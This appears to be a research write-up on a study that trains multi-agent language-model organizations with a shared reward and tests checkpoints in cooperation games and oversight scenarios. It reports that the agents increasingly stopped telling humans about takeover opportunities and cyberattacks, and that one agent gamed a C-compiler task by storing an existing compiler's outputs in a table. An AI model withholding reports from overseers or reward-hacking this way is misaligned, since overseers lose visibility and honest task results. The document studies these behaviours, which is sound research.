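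The clearer benefit is speed, which is roughly what a shared reward with a deadline encourages. By a measure that leaves out delays from busy servers, the organization took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. It took 48 minutes on one Olympiad problem, compared with 132 for the single agent.

Two other models did worse as organizations in the same software. Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model as Avalon, lost 2.7 points on average, and Inkling Small lost 5.2. Capable models therefore don't automatically coordinate well, although Zarov and colleagues note that these models may have done worse just because the unfamiliar tools were hard to use.

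Teams with more specialists wrote more code in total but less per specialist. Lines of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. In open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so eight wrote about 3.9 times as much. Many of the projects had a fixed specification, so extra lines may have been unnecessary. Some specialists could also have been lazy, which the study doesn't rule out because it doesn't measure each specialist's influence as Zhang and colleagues did.

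### Helping and checking during training

The organizations changed how they worked. In 15 software environments, "lead" roles grew from 1% of hires to 11%. The share of opening plans that gave each specialist a separate component fell from 71% to 36%, and the share in which one agent builds while others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

In one chess-engine project, the agent acting as lead engineer told the chief that the program passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests, listed which teammate was working on each group of failures, and offered to help them. The agent plainly represented the team's progress in words, but as with a probe's prediction, this doesn't show that its estimate of that progress determined what it did.

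The share of organizations with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Some reviews were valuable. In a mathematics task, a critic refuted a teammate's lemma with a counterexample, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 60% of attempts, up from 10%.

The average attempt also grew from 1.3 hours to 2.5 as the deadline moved, which gave agents more time to do any of these things at least once. If agents reviewed at a constant hourly rate, the longer attempts alone would raise the share with a review from 40% to about 63%, which is most of the reported rise. The same assumption would raise offers of help only from 10% to about 18%. Agents also wrote and read about three times as much text for reviews per hour, up from about 900 tokens to 2,900, and reviews became more common on benchmarks outside the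 training set. Agents therefore seem to have become more inclined both to review and to offer help, but the rise in the share of attempts with a review overstates the change in reviewing.

Among attempts at the same task, small teams received the highest reward when they spent 5% to 15% of their working time coordinating, and larger teams when they spent 15% to 20%. The link may not be causal, because harder problems may both require more coordination and yield lower rewards. Still, an update that reinforces whatever the better attempts contained would encourage moderate coordination, whether or not any agent aimed at the team's return.

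### Games and oversight outside training

Zarov and colleagues then tested ten checkpoints of the model, from step 50 to step 200, in situations it hadn't trained on, running each scenario 30 times per checkpoint.

| What they measured | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, no punishment: share of tokens given | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods with punishment: share given | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
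| Stag hunt: agents who chose the stag | 98% | steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
| Chance to take control from humans: runs with a report | 100% | at most 7% from step 100 | at most 7% |
| False safety document: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 | 53% |
| Cyberattack by other agents: runs with a report | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |

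In the stag hunt, eight agents play three rounds. In each round, every agent chooses either a hare, worth a guaranteed 4 tokens, or a stag, worth more but only if at least six agents choose it. The average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. Agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but explicitly selfish language didn't increase.

Caution of this kind makes sense for an agent that wants tokens for itself. Suppose a failed hunt pays nothing and each of the other seven agents chooses the stag with probability 0.56. An agent that joins them succeeds 34% of the time, so it should do so for its own sake only if the stag pays more than about 12 tokens. The group's total gives a different answer. There is a 22% chance that exactly five others have chosen the stag, in which case this agent's choice decides whether all six are paid, and an 11% chance that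 at least six have. If the stag pays $S$ tokens, switching from the hare changes the group's expected total by

$$6S \times 0.22 + S \times 0.11 - 4 \approx 1.46\,S - 4$$

(using unrounded probabilities). This is positive whenever $S$ is above about 2.7, and the stag yields more than 4. An agent trying to maximize the group's total should therefore have kept choosing the stag, even with partners this unreliable. But the game rewards each agent separately, so an agent may have thought its assigned goal was to earn tokens for itself.

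In the public-goods results, giving was about the same at step 200 as at step 50, and it varied too much to show a steady decline. But from step 150 on, nobody gave anything in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When punishment was available, giving stayed high throughout.

The agents' behavior in other games doesn't suggest simple selfishness either. When agents could spend tokens against a rival team, the share they spent that way fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. They kept more for themselves and gave more to their own team, but never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited everyone. In a fishing game, they asked for close to the sustainable catch at every checkpoint.

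The oversight scenarios separate refusing to do harm from telling a human about it. Refusal held. No agent took control from the human committee in 300 runs, none joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign the false safety document at every checkpoint. Reports to humans fell and stayed low in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, although most agents still recognized the problem. In the safety-document scenario, reporting fell and then recovered. (The model playing the attackers in the cyberattack changed for the last three checkpoints, but reports had almost stopped by then.)

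### A team goal, useful habits, or reinforcement learning in general?

A general aim of raising the group's return, if training had given the network one, would explain why offers of help increased but not why cooperation in the stag hunt declined. The agents might have such an aim only inside organizations like those in training. That would be hard to tell apart from a set of habits that these organizations bring out, and none of the study's tests was designed to do so.

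Habits that were rewarded in training explain more of the results. Reviewing work and helping teammates could raise the return before the deadline. Contacting an outside inspector took time and brought no reward, and Zarov and colleagues suggest that the lack of reward is one reason reporting declined. But this does not explain why reporting of the false safety document recovered late in training, when it was still unrewarded.

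The network also learned behaviors that raised its score but went against the stated task. One task was to write a C compiler from scratch. An agent instead ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table, which scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. An agent that finds such a shortcut may well be aiming at the score, which is then a different goal from the one in the prompt. A shared reward can teach agents to pursue the score together.

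Some of the changes may have little to do with sharing a reward. As training went on, the agents reasoned at greater length in the stag hunt and became more cautious. The special advantage for wealth tasks, which was meant to make agents avoid large losses, could have caused that caution without the collective reward. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or offered more alternatives to reporting.

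The control runs that exist compare ways of using the finished model. They show that the organization's accuracy comes mostly from extra computation and its speed from working in parallel, but they can't show which part of training caused a change in behavior. Several comparisons are missing:

- **A single agent trained on the same environments with the same computation.** If it also became cautious and stopped reporting, the collective reward would not be the cause. Zarov and colleagues say they couldn't afford this run. A fifth of Avalon's attempts used one agent, but they updated the same weights as the rest.
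- **The same organizations with individual rewards.** If these agents offered help just as often, the growth in helping could come from working side by side under a deadline.
- **The same games before reinforcement learning.** The tests begin at step 50, so they miss whatever the first quarter of training changed.

A test like the race in Fetch would take less work, because these agents read their goal in words. Researchers could tell a specialist that a teammate's part of the project had become far more valuable than its own, and that only one part could be finished before the deadline. They could then repeat the test with a teammate that could not finish in time. A specialist that aims at the team's return should give up its own work in the first case and keep going in the second, while one that habitually offers help should do so in both cases.
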